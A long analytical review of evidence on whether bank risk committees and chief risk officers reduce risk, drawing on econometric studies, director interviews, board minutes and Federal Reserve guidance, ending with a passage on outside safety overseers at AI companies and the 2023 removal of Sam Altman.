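Ellul and Yerramilli tried in several ways to rule out the possibility that more cautious banks simply have both stronger risk management and less risk. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in caution. A one-standard-deviation rise in a bank's risk management score was associated with a fall of about 13% in its tail risk the next year. But a bank's attitude to risk can change. A new chief executive might promote the chief risk officer and sell risky assets in the same year, and the resulting fall in risk would look like an effect of the promotion.

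They therefore looked for changes in controls that did not come from the bank's own attitude. Index scores rose sharply between 1998 and 2000, perhaps because of the Russian crisis and a 1999 law that let banks enter more kinds of business. For each bank, they used the rise at other banks of similar size to predict its later score, then tested whether the predicted score was related to risk. This method, called instrumental variables, gave results in the same direction, but the estimates for tail risk met only the loosest usual standard of statistical significance.

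The method works only if the changes at similar banks had no other connection with a bank's later risk. This is hard to establish because banks of similar size often have similar customers, businesses and supervisors. For instance, if mid-sized banks as a group became more careful after 1998, the resulting drop in risk could look like an effect of their controls.

Ellul and Yerramilli also ran a test that allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk had influenced both its present controls and its present risk. The resulting estimate was more than four times as large as the one from comparing each bank with itself, which is hard to believe. The test got a perfect score on a standard check, but statisticians often treat a perfect score as a warning that the check has too little power to detect a problem.

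Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' attitudes cannot explain the whole relationship. That seems reasonable because several imperfect methods gave results in the same direction. But the evidence doesn't show how much of the difference between banks would remain if regulators gave a reluctant bank the same controls.

### Which boss the risk officer reports to

Aebi and colleagues examined whether the CRO reports to the board or to the chief executive, which the index leaves out. They expected a CRO who reported to the chief executive to have trouble restraining growth that the chief executive wanted. They found enough detail for only 85 of their banks, mostly the larger ones.

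In the main comparison, share returns were about 24 percentage points higher at banks whose CRO reported directly to the board, and about 28 points lower at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive, than at banks with neither arrangement. Each difference is about as large as the average loss at the 85 banks, which was 26%.

These results also come from very few banks. Of the 85, seven had a CRO who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive. A couple of unusual banks in either group could have produced much of the result. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for many other differences between the banks and found similar results with another measure of performance, but neither step makes up for having only 13 banks in the two groups.

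They also could not rule out the cautious-bank explanation. They acknowledge that they had no valid instrument, which would be a factor that changed a bank's reporting lines but was otherwise unrelated to its performance. A board that insisted on hearing directly from its CRO before the crisis was probably unusual in other ways.

In the same study, having a dedicated risk committee made no reliable difference to share returns among the 372 banks, but only about 30 of them had one. Among the 85 larger banks, those with a committee had worse returns unless it met often. By those estimates, a bank with a committee was expected to do better than one without only if the committee met at least about seven times a year. The average was about four meetings, which is also the minimum that Regulation YY now requires.

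Frequent meetings may have helped, or boards that took risk seriously may have met more often. A regulator can require more meetings, but directors may not use them the way directors who chose to meet did. Aebi and colleagues did not separately test the dual reporting that Regulation YY requires, and SVB's experience suggests that direct reporting to the board helps little if directors don't use it.

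Some later work supports the idea that the board's role in managing risk matters. Gontarek and Belghitar (2018), in *Risk governance*, found that American bank holding companies whose boards adopted practices for setting a risk appetite performed better and had lower tail risk. Regulators had pressed banks to adopt such practices after the crisis, but the banks that adopted them most fully may again have been the more cautious ones. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have overturned the crisis-era results or found a better way to separate the effect of strong controls from the caution of the banks that chose them.

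## Studies of banks that the law forced to form a risk committee

Dodd-Frank required every large listed bank holding company to have a risk committee by July 2015, whether or not its board thought one was useful. Some banks therefore formed a committee for a reason that had little to do with their own attitude to risk, which let researchers study the effects of oversight at banks that had not chosen it. Economists call this a natural experiment because the law changed oversight at some banks and not at others, much as a researcher would in a trial.

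Forced adopters are banks that formed a risk committee because of the law. Voluntary adopters already had one, so how their risk changed after 2010 gives some idea of how the forced adopters' risk would have changed without the requirement. Two groups of economists have made this comparison, and neither concluded that forced adopters became less risky.

### How committees spread

Many large banks had a risk committee well before the law required one. Stulz and three co-authors (2026) tracked listed American banks from 2003 to 2018. Among banks with more than $10 billion in assets, 20% had a risk committee in 2003, more than 45% from 2007 and more than 90% from 2014. Smaller banks followed without a general legal requirement, and about 54% of them had a committee by 2018.

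In the group's 2021 draft, which used a larger sample, the share of large banks with a risk committee rose during the crisis, from 42% in 2008 to 57% in 2009, the year before Dodd-Frank became law. Stulz and his co-authors suggest that supervisors may have been pressing boards to add committees, or that the crisis had made boards take rare disasters more seriously. If supervisors were pressing boards, some of the banks counted as voluntary adopters did not act entirely by choice.

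The early adopters were mostly the kinds of banks that the group's theory predicted. In 2006, committees were more common at large banks with complex businesses and at banks with less capital. The group found only limited evidence that powerful chief executives had stopped banks from forming committees. Boards with many directors who had joined under the current chief executive were less likely to have a committee, but this pattern appeared in only one of the group's five main comparisons.

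The forced adopters were therefore probably smaller and simpler than the voluntary ones, with more capital to absorb losses. According to the group's theory, a committee should help such banks least. A study of forced adopters can show whether extending the requirement to them was worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence of what a committee does for a bank like JPMorgan.

### Comparing the change at two groups of banks

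The main method in both studies is difference-in-differences. Suppose that the daily volatility of forced adopters' shares fell from 3.0% before they formed a committee to 2.0% afterwards. Markets calmed down after the crisis, so the committees can't take credit for the whole fall. If volatility at the banks that already had committees fell from 2.8% to 2.1% over the same years, a fall of 0.7 points would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the new committees is what remains:

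(2.0 − 3.0) − (2.1 − 2.8) = −0.3 percentage points

The method assumes only that, without the new committees, risk would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The groups can start with different levels of risk.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to 52 banks that had more than $10 billion in assets both when Congress passed the law and when the Federal Reserve measured their assets for it in 2014. In 2010, 38 of these banks already had a risk committee and 14 did not. Banks had up to five years to comply, so for each of those 14, the economists left out the years when it was still waiting to form a committee. For a bank that formed its committee in 2012, the years up to 2010 count as "before" and the years from 2013 count as "after."

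| | Daily volatility before | Daily volatility after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 banks that already had a committee | 2.9% | 1.6% | −1.3 points |
| 14 forced adopters | 2.6% | 1.7% | −0.9 points |

Risk fell sharply in both groups, but by 0.4 points less at the forced adopters. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, and it shrank to about 0.1 points when the economists adjusted for differences such as size, capital and profits. Without the other group for comparison, the one-third drop in volatility at the forced adopters might have looked like evidence that the law had worked.

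Much of the drop in volatility came from the end of the crisis. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the fall after the law shrank from 1.1 points to about 0.2. Leaving out those years also makes the comparison fairer, because volatility had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had committees. It therefore had further to fall at those banks, which could have made the forced adopters look worse than they were. Even without the crisis years, volatility at the forced adopters did not fall reliably more or less than at the other banks.

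### Comparing banks on either side of $10 billion

The second method, regression discontinuity, uses the law's cutoff of $10 billion in assets. A bank with $9 billion is much like one with $11 billion, but the law required only the larger one to have a risk committee. Risk may change gradually with size, but there is no obvious reason for it to jump at exactly $10 billion unless the rules that start there have an effect.

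Suppose that volatility averages 2.00% at banks with $8 billion in assets and, below the line, falls by 0.02 percentage points for every extra $1 billion. On that trend, banks with $12 billion would average 1.92%. If they average 1.72% instead, and the whole difference appears as a sudden drop at the line, the estimated effect of crossing it is −0.2 percentage points.

In the 2019 working paper, Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion from 2011 onward. They left out banks below the $10 billion threshold that had chosen to form a committee, and banks above it that had one before the law. Volatility averaged about 1.9% both just below and just above the threshold, and they found no sign of a jump.

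This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The test used only 69 to 75 annual observations, and its margins of error were too wide to rule out a fall in volatility of a third or more. The economists could not run the test for the CRO requirement, because only three usable banks were near the $50 billion line. Banks can also stay below a cutoff by growing more slowly or selling assets. One bank in the sample was above $10 billion in 2010 and had dropped below it by the time the size test applied, although the paper does not establish why.

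### The result across 120 tests

*Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024) is the published version of this research. It extends the data, which start in 2005, to 2018 and uses five measures of risk: share volatility, tail risk, the expected chance of default, the use of derivatives and nonperforming loans. The economists combined these measures with the two methods and with different definitions and adjustments to produce 120 estimates of the effect of a mandated committee or CRO.

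The economists told CLS Blue Sky Blog that 3% of the 120 estimates (about 4) showed a statistically significant fall in risk, as Congress had intended, and 14% (about 17) showed a significant rise. The other 83% showed no significant change. If the requirement had no effect and the economists used the common 5% standard of significance, chance alone would produce about three falls and three rises, so the falls are no more common than one would expect by chance.

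The rises are more common than that, but they are weak evidence that oversight makes banks more dangerous. The estimates reuse the same banks many times, so a few unusual banks could account for most of the rises. The clearest rise in the 2019 version was at banks that had to appoint a CRO. Their volatility was about 0.4 points higher than the comparison implied, or nearly a quarter of a typical bank's volatility. But there were only four such banks, and the result disappeared when the economists left out the crisis years.

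Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin nonetheless found something similar in work that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite. Banks that hired a CRO between 1995 and 2010 went on to use more risky derivatives. The researchers attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take risks afterwards. But those banks chose to hire a CRO, and may have done so because they already planned to expand in derivatives.

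One result in the 2019 paper favors the requirement, and the paper probably dismisses it too quickly. After the usual adjustments, a Moody's estimate of the chance of default within a year fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at forced adopters than at other banks, a large difference given that the typical bank's chance was about 0.4%. The paper's conclusion says that the effect vanishes without the crisis years, but in its tables the effect loses statistical significance only under the stricter definition of a risk committee, which requires an independent chair and quarterly meetings. When any risk committee counts, the fall is still significant without those years. However, the unadjusted averages point the other way, and the comparison around the $10 billion line showed no effect on this measure.

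The economists also counted how often banks used the word "risk" in proxy statements, the documents that companies send to shareholders before they vote. Between 2005 and 2015, the average count rose from 173 to 306 at banks forced to form a committee and from 261 to 426 at banks that already had one, so the requirement does not explain the increase. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of the research from one of the economists' universities, offers two explanations for the overall finding. Other parts of risk management may matter more than the committee, or the banks that stood to benefit from a committee may already have had one.

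### Voluntary and forced adopters

Stulz and his co-authors first asked whether having a risk committee had helped banks in the crisis. In 2006, 61 banks in their sample were large enough that Dodd-Frank would have covered them, and 24 of these had a risk committee. After adjustment for size, capital and several features of the board, those 24 did not have less volatile shares, lower tail risk or smaller loan losses than the others in 2007 and 2008. Their return on assets was slightly lower. Committees with more expert members did no better. The banks had chosen whether to have a committee, so the comparison has the same weakness as the other crisis studies, but it does not support the idea that more committees would have made the crisis less severe.

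The group then compared each large bank before and after it formed a committee, using data from 2003 to 2018. They treated committees formed before 2010 as voluntary and those formed in 2010 or later as forced. They measured a committee's expertise as the share of its members who had served on another company's risk committee, worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or held an MBA or master's degree in finance.

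| | Voluntary adopters | Forced adopters |
|---|---|---|
| After forming a committee | Lower tail risk, but higher volatility and lower returns to shareholders | No reliable change in risk or performance |
| With more experts on the committee | Fewer nonperforming loans and a higher Sharpe ratio | Higher loan losses and higher profits |

If a voluntary adopter's committee went from having no experts to being half experts, the bank would be expected to have nonperforming loans lower by 0.25% of its assets. That is half the 2006 average for banks with a committee, which was 0.5% of assets. Among forced adopters, banks with more experts on the committee had larger loan losses and larger profits, which may mean that they took more risk and received some reward for it.

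Stulz and his co-authors summarize their results as showing that voluntary adopters "exhibit lower risk," especially with more expert committees, but the results are more mixed. Tail risk fell and volatility rose at voluntary adopters, and expertise had no reliable relationship with tail risk. Tail risk can fall while volatility rises if a bank's shares move more on ordinary days and less on terrible ones. A good committee might even aim for that, by accepting everyday risks and refusing the ones that could make the bank fail. But shareholders at these banks also earned less, so it isn't clear that they benefited overall.

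The results also changed between versions. In the 2021 draft, Stulz and his co-authors found no significant change in risk at either voluntary or forced adopters. That draft used a larger sample (95 large banks in 2006 instead of 61), counted committees formed during 2010 as voluntary rather than forced, and did not report results for expertise. The finding that forced adopters' risk did not fall held in both versions. The finding that voluntary adopters' tail risk fell depends on which banks are in the sample and how the researchers classify them, so it deserves less confidence.

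The figures could mean that committees work when banks want them, but they also fit the cautious-bank explanation, since a board that becomes more worried about risk may recruit an expert committee and tighten its lending in the same year. Many of the voluntary committees were formed during the crisis, when boards had good reason to do both. Counting an MBA as risk expertise is also generous, and the measure may partly identify banks that recruit a certain kind of director.

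### What could hide a benefit

A finding of no significant effect can mean that committees do nothing or that the study could not detect their effect, and with 14 forced adopters the second is a serious possibility. Given the margins of error in the 2019 paper, a forced committee could have cut tail risk by about a tenth, or by about 30% if only committees that met the main legal requirements count. The first figure is close to the 11% difference that Ellul and Yerramilli found between banks with stronger and weaker risk management in the crisis. The two studies of forced adopters therefore contradict that earlier research less than their conclusions suggest, because they are better at ruling out a large effect than a moderate one.

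Share prices may also fail to reflect the kind of risk that Congress cared about most. The years after 2010 were fairly calm, and both studies stop in 2018, before the failures of 2023, so it would have been hard to see whether a committee could prevent a rare disaster. If each of the 14 forced adopters had a 1% chance of failing in any year, the chance that none of them failed in four years would be 57%. If their new committees halved each bank's risk, that chance would rise to 76%. The most likely outcome in both cases is that no bank fails, so researchers could not tell from the record of one small group whether the committees had helped. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also excluded banks that had failed or been acquired, so their 2019 paper could not have shown whether committees prevented failures.

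Dodd-Frank's other rules also make the committees' effect harder to isolate. The law introduced stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Banks that already had committees faced these rules too, so the comparison cancels out the rules' effects if they were the same for both groups. But those banks tended to be larger and to trade more, so the rules may have reduced their risk by more. The comparison would then understate any reduction in risk that the new committees achieved.

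The comparison around $10 billion should err in the other direction, because banks above that line had to run yearly stress tests as well as form a committee, while those just below it had to do neither. Any benefit from the stress tests would have made the committees look better than they were. The economists still found no jump in risk, which is only mildly reassuring about the first method because the sample was small.

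Separate evidence suggests that the strictness of supervision affects risk. *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) studies the 2018 law that relaxed Dodd-Frank. It uses data on 91 banks from 2015 to early 2020 to compare banks with assets of $50 billion to $250 billion, which the law freed from many of the stricter rules, with banks of $10 billion to $50 billion. After the law, the larger banks took more risk and earned higher profits, even though they still had to have a risk committee. The increase in risk was smaller at banks with higher ratings for corporate governance, which suggests that good boards restrained risk to some extent. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the same law freed the smaller banks from the duty to have a committee.

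Banks could also choose when to comply, as Stulz and his co-authors acknowledge. The committee would look effective if a board formed it after deciding to take less risk, and useless if the board formed it because problems were building up. Some forced adopters would surely have formed a committee anyway. More than half of the smaller banks had done so by 2018 without being covered by the general requirement, so a large bank that formed one in 2013 may have done so willingly.

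Even with these problems, the results are not evidence that the requirement worked. Some of the problems would hide a benefit and others would exaggerate one, and two research groups with different samples reached the same main conclusion. Congress expected risk to fall at banks that had lacked a committee, and the burden of proof is on those who still believe it did. The studies do not rule out a moderate reduction in ordinary risk, or protection against disasters that had not yet happened by 2018.

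### Whether oversight improved without reducing risk

Defenders of risk committees can argue that average risk is the wrong thing to measure, because better information may lead some banks to take less risk and others to take more. If seven of the 14 banks forced to form a committee lowered their volatility by 0.3 points and the other seven raised theirs by the same amount, the average effect would be zero even though every committee had changed its bank's behavior. Balasubramanyan and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for their findings, but they also consider it possible that banks set up committees without giving them any power.

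The defenders' reply can be roughly tested. If forced committees moved banks toward a better level of risk, the banks' Sharpe ratios should have risen. Stulz and his co-authors found such a rise only at voluntary adopters with more expert committees, and nothing comparable at forced adopters. This counts against the reply, although the Sharpe ratio is noisy and leaves out any benefit to depositors and the public. A better test would compare each bank's actual risk with the level its board had chosen, but banks rarely publish that level in a form researchers could use.

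Some evidence suggests that the requirement improved audit committees' oversight of financial reporting. Before the law, many banks had a single committee for both audit and risk, and separating the two reduced the audit committee's workload. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2021), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, compared 23 banks that had to split a joint committee with 22 that already had separate ones.

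They looked at the money that banks set aside each year for loans that may go bad. Managers have some freedom over this figure and can use it to make profits look steadier than they are. The researchers estimated how much each bank should have set aside, given its loans and the economy, and treated the gap between this and the actual figure as a sign of manipulation. After the law, the gap shrank at the affected banks by 0.22% of their loans, relative to the other banks. This is a very large improvement, since the average gap in the whole sample was only 0.26%. The improvement was smaller where members of the audit committee sat on many other committees or boards, which fits the explanation that directors had been overloaded before the law.

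The size of the effect is uncertain, and so is what it means for safety. The researchers measured the improvement from 2010, but banks had until 2015 to separate their committees, so some of the improvement may have come before the change that supposedly caused it. The improvement also came from banks that had been setting aside more than expected. Smaller reserves may make a bank's accounts more accurate, but they also leave it with less protection against losses. The researchers tested whether the affected banks had simply been prudent about riskier loans, and concluded that they had not.

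Like Balasubramanyan and colleagues, the researchers started with 52 large banks, but they classified 23 of them as forced by the law to change, compared with 14 in the other study. They looked at committees in 2009 rather than 2010 and counted every joint audit and risk committee as falling short of the law. With so few banks, moving nine between groups could change the results.

In *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* (2026), the legal scholar Wishnick proposes instead that forced committees did not reduce risk because nobody told them to. The Fed had power over the committees' duties, membership, pay and legal liability. He found that it had not used this power to give them an explicit duty to protect the public, to tie directors' pay to the bank's safety or to punish directors who knowingly let a bank exceed its limits, so the committees still serve shareholders. Besides SVB,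 he cites Credit Suisse, which lost $5.5 billion by lending to one rich investor's family office while its US risk committee operated under the Fed's rules.

This explanation fits the theory that loyal directors may approve risks whose costs fall on others. It also limits what we can conclude from the studies about committees in general, because they tested only the kind that the Fed created. Wishnick thinks the Fed could use its existing powers to rewrite committees' charters, change how it lets banks pay committee members, and take action against individual directors. He accepts that this might make directors harder to recruit and reduce the information they receive. Adams and Ferreira's model gives a reason to take the second problem seriously, since managers may tell a committee less once its members have more reason to stop them.

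## What risk committees do: interviews, minutes and supervisors' reviews

The studies of forced adopters could not show whether the new committees had no real influence or worked hard without changing average risk. Interviews with directors and records of their meetings show more directly what the committees do.

### Interviews with committee chairs

In 2017 Stulz and three co-authors interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees at listed American financial companies, 14 of them banks. One of the four conducted every interview, mostly by phone, after the group promised not to identify anyone. The interviews averaged 132 minutes. Six of the chairs were running other companies at the time, and nearly half had retired. Only one had ever been a chief risk officer.

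All 18 chairs who answered a question about their main contact at the company named the CRO. The group later used two AI language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort the 14 bank transcripts by what the chairs reported. Every chair who addressed the subject said they talked to the CRO between meetings without the chief executive. Most of the committees also held private sessions with the CRO, which SVB's committee never did.

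The bank chairs estimated that their committees spent an average of 53.7% of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for an inspection or dealing with the results of the last one. If a committee met four times a year for three hours each time, it would have about five and a half hours left for everything else. The burden seemed heaviest at banks that had to run stress tests.

Chairs disagreed about whether this time was well spent. One thought regulators raised subjects "for a reason" and the subjects belonged on the agenda anyway. Another complained that regulators steered the committee toward less risky areas than the ones it wanted to discuss. It's also unclear whether other subjects got too little time as a result. Among transcripts with a clear answer, GPT-5 Mini classified 38% of committees as having enough time for new issues, while Gemini classified 75% that way.

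Regulators also dealt directly with risk committee chairs. One chair described a call from a head examiner about how the committee worked. In an early draft, Stulz and his co-authors wrote that the committees seemed to be partly a way for regulators to monitor and influence banks' risk-taking. If so, a committee could be busy and useful to supervisors without the bank's directors exercising much independent judgment.

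None of the chairs wanted to hand risk back to the audit committee, even at companies that had formed a risk committee because of Dodd-Frank. One chair recalled that a former chief executive had resisted a risk committee and the board formed one only under the next chief executive. This supports the idea that some banks lacked a risk committee because a powerful executive didn't want the scrutiny, but it is a single case.

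### Whether the committees are rubber stamps

Stulz and his co-authors conclude from the interviews that risk committees do more than approve what managers propose. In Fluck and Khanna's model, a passive board leaves information gathering to the chief executive, but the chairs in the interviews sought information themselves, usually without the chief executive.

That is good evidence against the most passive kind of committee, at least at these banks. But the chairs were describing their own work, and they came from a pool of 203 companies. A director who agrees to talk for two hours about a risk committee probably takes the job more seriously than most. Stulz and his co-authors acknowledge that this was a convenience sample but see no reason to think it biased their findings. That is hard to accept when the question is how diligent chairs are. The four economists disclose that one of them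 chairs a bank's board and two others have consulted in the industry.

On a scale of 1 to 5, the chairs gave an average score of 4.4 for whether their committees had the right information. But an active chair can still be badly informed if the CRO is mistaken. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired Wells Fargo's risk committee, might have given a similar score in early 2015, after the CRO's reassurances about sales practices.

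Talking to people below the CRO would reduce that danger. One chair described asking them the same questions to "see if you get consistent answers." But few of the transcripts showed clearly whether chairs spoke to such staff without the CRO or chief executive present. Only about four or five of the 14 bank chairs clearly did, depending on the language model used.

The chairs also reported little conflict. Their average rating for how often the committee disagreed with managers about risk policy was 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. Several explained that managers consulted them early and settled most problems before the meeting, and one said proposals arrived "fully baked."

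Low disagreement in committee meetings doesn't show whether anyone checked the proposals beforehand. Suppose managers at each of two banks prepare 100 proposals, 20 of which have serious flaws. At the first bank, the chair and the CRO find and fix 18 of the flawed proposals before the meeting, and the committee objects to the other two. At the second, nobody checks the proposals before the meeting, and the committee objects to two of the flawed ones and approves the other 18. Both committees object to 2% of proposals. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how the proposals changed before they reached the committee, and the interviews contain only the chairs' general impressions of those changes.

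A committee's formal powers may matter more than how well its chair gets on with the CRO. As of January 2020, Bank of America's risk committee had to approve the appointment and removal of the CRO, according to charters that Stulz and his co-authors reviewed. Huntington Bancshares' committee appointed and removed its chief risk executive and approved that person's pay. Both arrangements go further than Regulation YY requires, and they should make a CRO less afraid to contradict the chief executive.

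### What minutes show

Studying minutes avoids relying on directors' accounts of themselves. *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyzed the minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Each company provided a year of uncensored minutes from between 2007 and 2009, which recorded what every person said. The minutes covered 402 meetings, 247 of them committee meetings.

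| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| The subject was supervision rather than a business decision | About two-thirds of items |
| The board had more than one option to choose from | 1% of items |
| Directors asked for more information or an update | 8% of items |
| Directors took an initiative, such as changing a proposal | 8.1% of items |
| Directors voted wholly or partly against the chief executive | 2.5% of decisions |

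In 63% of meetings, directors asked for more information, changed something or objected (the last three things in the table) at least once. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach therefore call boards "active monitors." That figure makes the boards sound busier than they were, because an average meeting covered about six items and directors did one of these things on only 19% of items.

They also tended to be active on smaller matters. In a longer working version of the study, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that boards rejected all or part of 4.5% of proposals about staff and benefits, but only 1% of those about the business. One board spent two meetings on who should get a company car, then wrote a new policy. At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner and told the board afterward, and the directors voted only on the legal papers.

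The minutes of two boards' budget discussions show that votes can hide disagreement. Both boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too high. One demanded large cuts and got them. At the other company, the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget. A count of votes would record disagreement only at the first company.

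In one case that closely resembles the theory of withheld information, a company's operating results became so poor that the chief executive stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that the company needed a new chief executive. Some of them made this clear to the incumbent, who found another job, and the public announcement described an ordinary resignation. At least two of the four chief executive departures in the sample were forced in ways outsiders could not have known about, so boards sometimes act more firmly than public records suggest.

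Banks differ from these companies in ways that could make their directors more active. Government ministers appointed the Israeli directors, who earned about $185 to $350 per meeting and whose reappointment did not depend on how the company performed. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to do more. They also cite earlier interviews in which directors of large American companies were similarly reluctant to confront the chief executive. Open disagreement is probably uncommon on boards in general, so the bank chairs' score of 1.7 is weak evidence for or against their committees.

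Bank minutes might be harder to interpret than the Israeli ones, because supervisors read them. The chair of a large bank's risk committee told Stulz's group that the committee documented its discussions carefully because regulators look for "evidence of credible challenge." Directors who know this may ask more questions so that the minutes record them. The Israeli minutes leave out conversations between meetings, and the chief executive attended nearly every meeting, so the minutes can't show how much directors learn when the chief executive is absent.

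### What the Federal Reserve found

The Federal Reserve spent several years reviewing how boards worked, mainly at the largest banks, and discussed its findings with independent directors. Its *Proposed Guidance on Supervisory Expectation for Boards of Directors* (2017) said that the quantity and complexity of the information directors received could overwhelm them, and that they were "inherently disadvantaged" because they depended on senior managers for its quality and availability.

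The Fed published these conclusions without saying how many boards it had studied or how often it found each problem. But they fit both Wells Fargo, where the sales abuses were buried in long reports, and SVB, where the risk committee's reports contained too little information. Longer reports would have made matters worse at Wells Fargo, and a shorter summary by the same managers might have hidden even more.

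The Federal Reserve's own findings support the chairs' complaints about regulatory work. It identified 27 of its letters to banks that together contained more than 170 expectations of boards, many of which had little to do with a board's main responsibilities. In 2021 the Fed revised 12 of the letters, made nine inactive and kept six unchanged, according to Mayer Brown's *US FRB Finalizes Board Effectiveness Guidance* (2021). The interviews took place before these changes, so committees may now spend less than half their time on regulatory matters, but no later survey seems to have measured this.

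The 2017 proposal would also have sent most supervisory criticisms to senior managers instead of the board. The existing policy sent every criticism to the board, and many directors had come to believe they should fix the problems themselves. The change would have saved directors time but made them rely on managers to tell them what supervisors had found. As a safeguard, the Fed proposed that directors still receive criticisms of the board itself and problems that managers had failed to fix.

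The final version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Board of Directors' Effectiveness* (2021), covers holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, and supervisors use it when they rate a bank's governance. It recommends that directors tell managers what information they need and complain if they don't get it. Directors should also look for information outside regular meetings, including from staff below the chief executive's direct reports. The risk committee should communicate directly with the CRO and ask for an explanation if the bank keeps breaching its limits. Boards should be able to hire their own advisers.

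In 2017 the Fed proposed that an effective board should be able to name specific decisions that its risk staff's independence, or lack of it, had materially affected. This was a useful test, because a committee that meets the CRO every month but can't name one such decision may be getting little from the meetings. The final guidance dropped the test and asks boards more generally to monitor the risk staff's independence and to act if the bank ignores their views.

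The guidance had been in force for more than a year when supervisors told SVB's board in May 2022 that its oversight was inadequate. Supervisors can use such guidance as a standard for criticizing a weak board, but directors can ignore it for a long time.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Fed has changed what its examiners do about weak governance, though it does not appear to have withdrawn the 2021 guidance. In October 2025, the heads of its supervision staff told examiners to pay less attention to processes and documentation that posed no material risk, as reported in American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*. In February 2026, the Fed told banks that it would review its outstanding private warnings and drop those that did not fit the new approach, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (2026).

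In April, Guynn and Williams (2026) gave examiners fuller instructions in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*. Examiners should issue a formal safety warning only if a weakness has caused significant financial harm or created "a significant probability of significant harm." For smaller problems, they may make suggestions that the bank is free to ignore. They must also stop giving management and risk management more weight than other factors in a bank's overall rating.

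These rules would probably make it harder for supervisors to criticize a risk committee that never meets its CRO alone, since it is difficult to prove that this habit will cause a loss. But they might have led to faster action on SVB's bonds. Guynn and Williams wrote that a loss would clearly count as significant if it would leave a bank short of capital when its assets are valued at market prices, and SVB's long-term bonds had lost much of their market value well before the bank failed. Supervisors who concentrate on financial risks may spot a dangerous position sooner, but they have less chance to fix a weak board before it approves such a position.

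The instructions also end most horizontal reviews, in which supervisors examine the same practice at several large banks. A review can go ahead only if a senior official decides it is worth its cost. This will make it harder for the Fed to learn which boards oversee risk well.

### Which practices have evidence behind them

Duchin and his colleagues found that outside directors helped most at companies that outsiders could easily learn about. That suggests boards should benefit from more sources of information, but it doesn't show which sources are worth having. The evidence for specific practices at banks varies a good deal.

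| Practice | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Paying the CRO well relative to the chief executive | Lower tail risk at 72 bank holding companies, though cautious banks may explain some of it |
| Having the CRO report directly to the board | Much better share returns in the crisis, but at only seven banks |
| Holding frequent committee meetings | Better results in the crisis in two studies, at banks that chose how often to meet |
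| Meeting the CRO in private | Common among the chairs interviewed and absent at SVB |
| Talking to staff below the CRO | One chair's explanation, and the events at Wells Fargo |
| Hiring the committee's own advisers | Investigations after something had gone wrong |

The last three practices are mainly recommendations. Neither Ellul and Yerramilli's index nor the study by Aebi and colleagues recorded any of them, so the two studies can't show whether banks that used these practices took less risk or lost less money.

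Private sessions take very little time or money and remove an obvious reason for a CRO to stay quiet, which is probably reason enough to hold them. But they can't give the board facts that the CRO lacks, and at Wells Fargo the retail division kept facts from both the CRO and the board.

Access to lower-level staff might have helped there. A director who had visited a few regional managers in 2012 could have heard the complaint about sales goals that Lisa Stevens took to the CRO. But staff may say little if they expect their boss to find out, as Stevens's boss did. Managers may also become more guarded with directors who go around them, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts.

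An adviser's usefulness depends a lot on who hires them and who hears the results. BlackRock advised SVB's managers, who were free to disregard the advice. The lawyers who investigated Wells Fargo worked for its independent directors and found out what had been missing from the presentation to the risk committee. But they had a huge record to search and were looking for a problem that was already known. An adviser who spends a few days a year with a risk committee would have much less information.

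Supervisors are in the best position to test these practices. They can find out which committees meet alone with the CRO or hire advisers, and could check whether those banks later breach their limits less often or correct breaches sooner. Cautious banks could again distort the comparison, since they may be more likely both to adopt the practices and to stay within their limits anyway. The evidence would be more convincing if the Fed required the practices at some banks before others.

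## Outside safety overseers at AI companies: their powers and information

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an outside safety overseer, meaning a person or body attached to the company but outside its management whose job is to oversee safety. OpenAI's is a board committee that can halt the release of a model. Anthropic's is a trust that cannot halt a release directly but elects most of the company's directors.

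Meta also supports an outside body, the Oversight Board, through a trust. In the trust agreement (Oversight Board, 2023), Meta commits to following the board's "individual content decisions," which concern what people may post on Meta's platforms, not whether an AI model is safe to release.

### The removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

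Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples of the missing information in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She also said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

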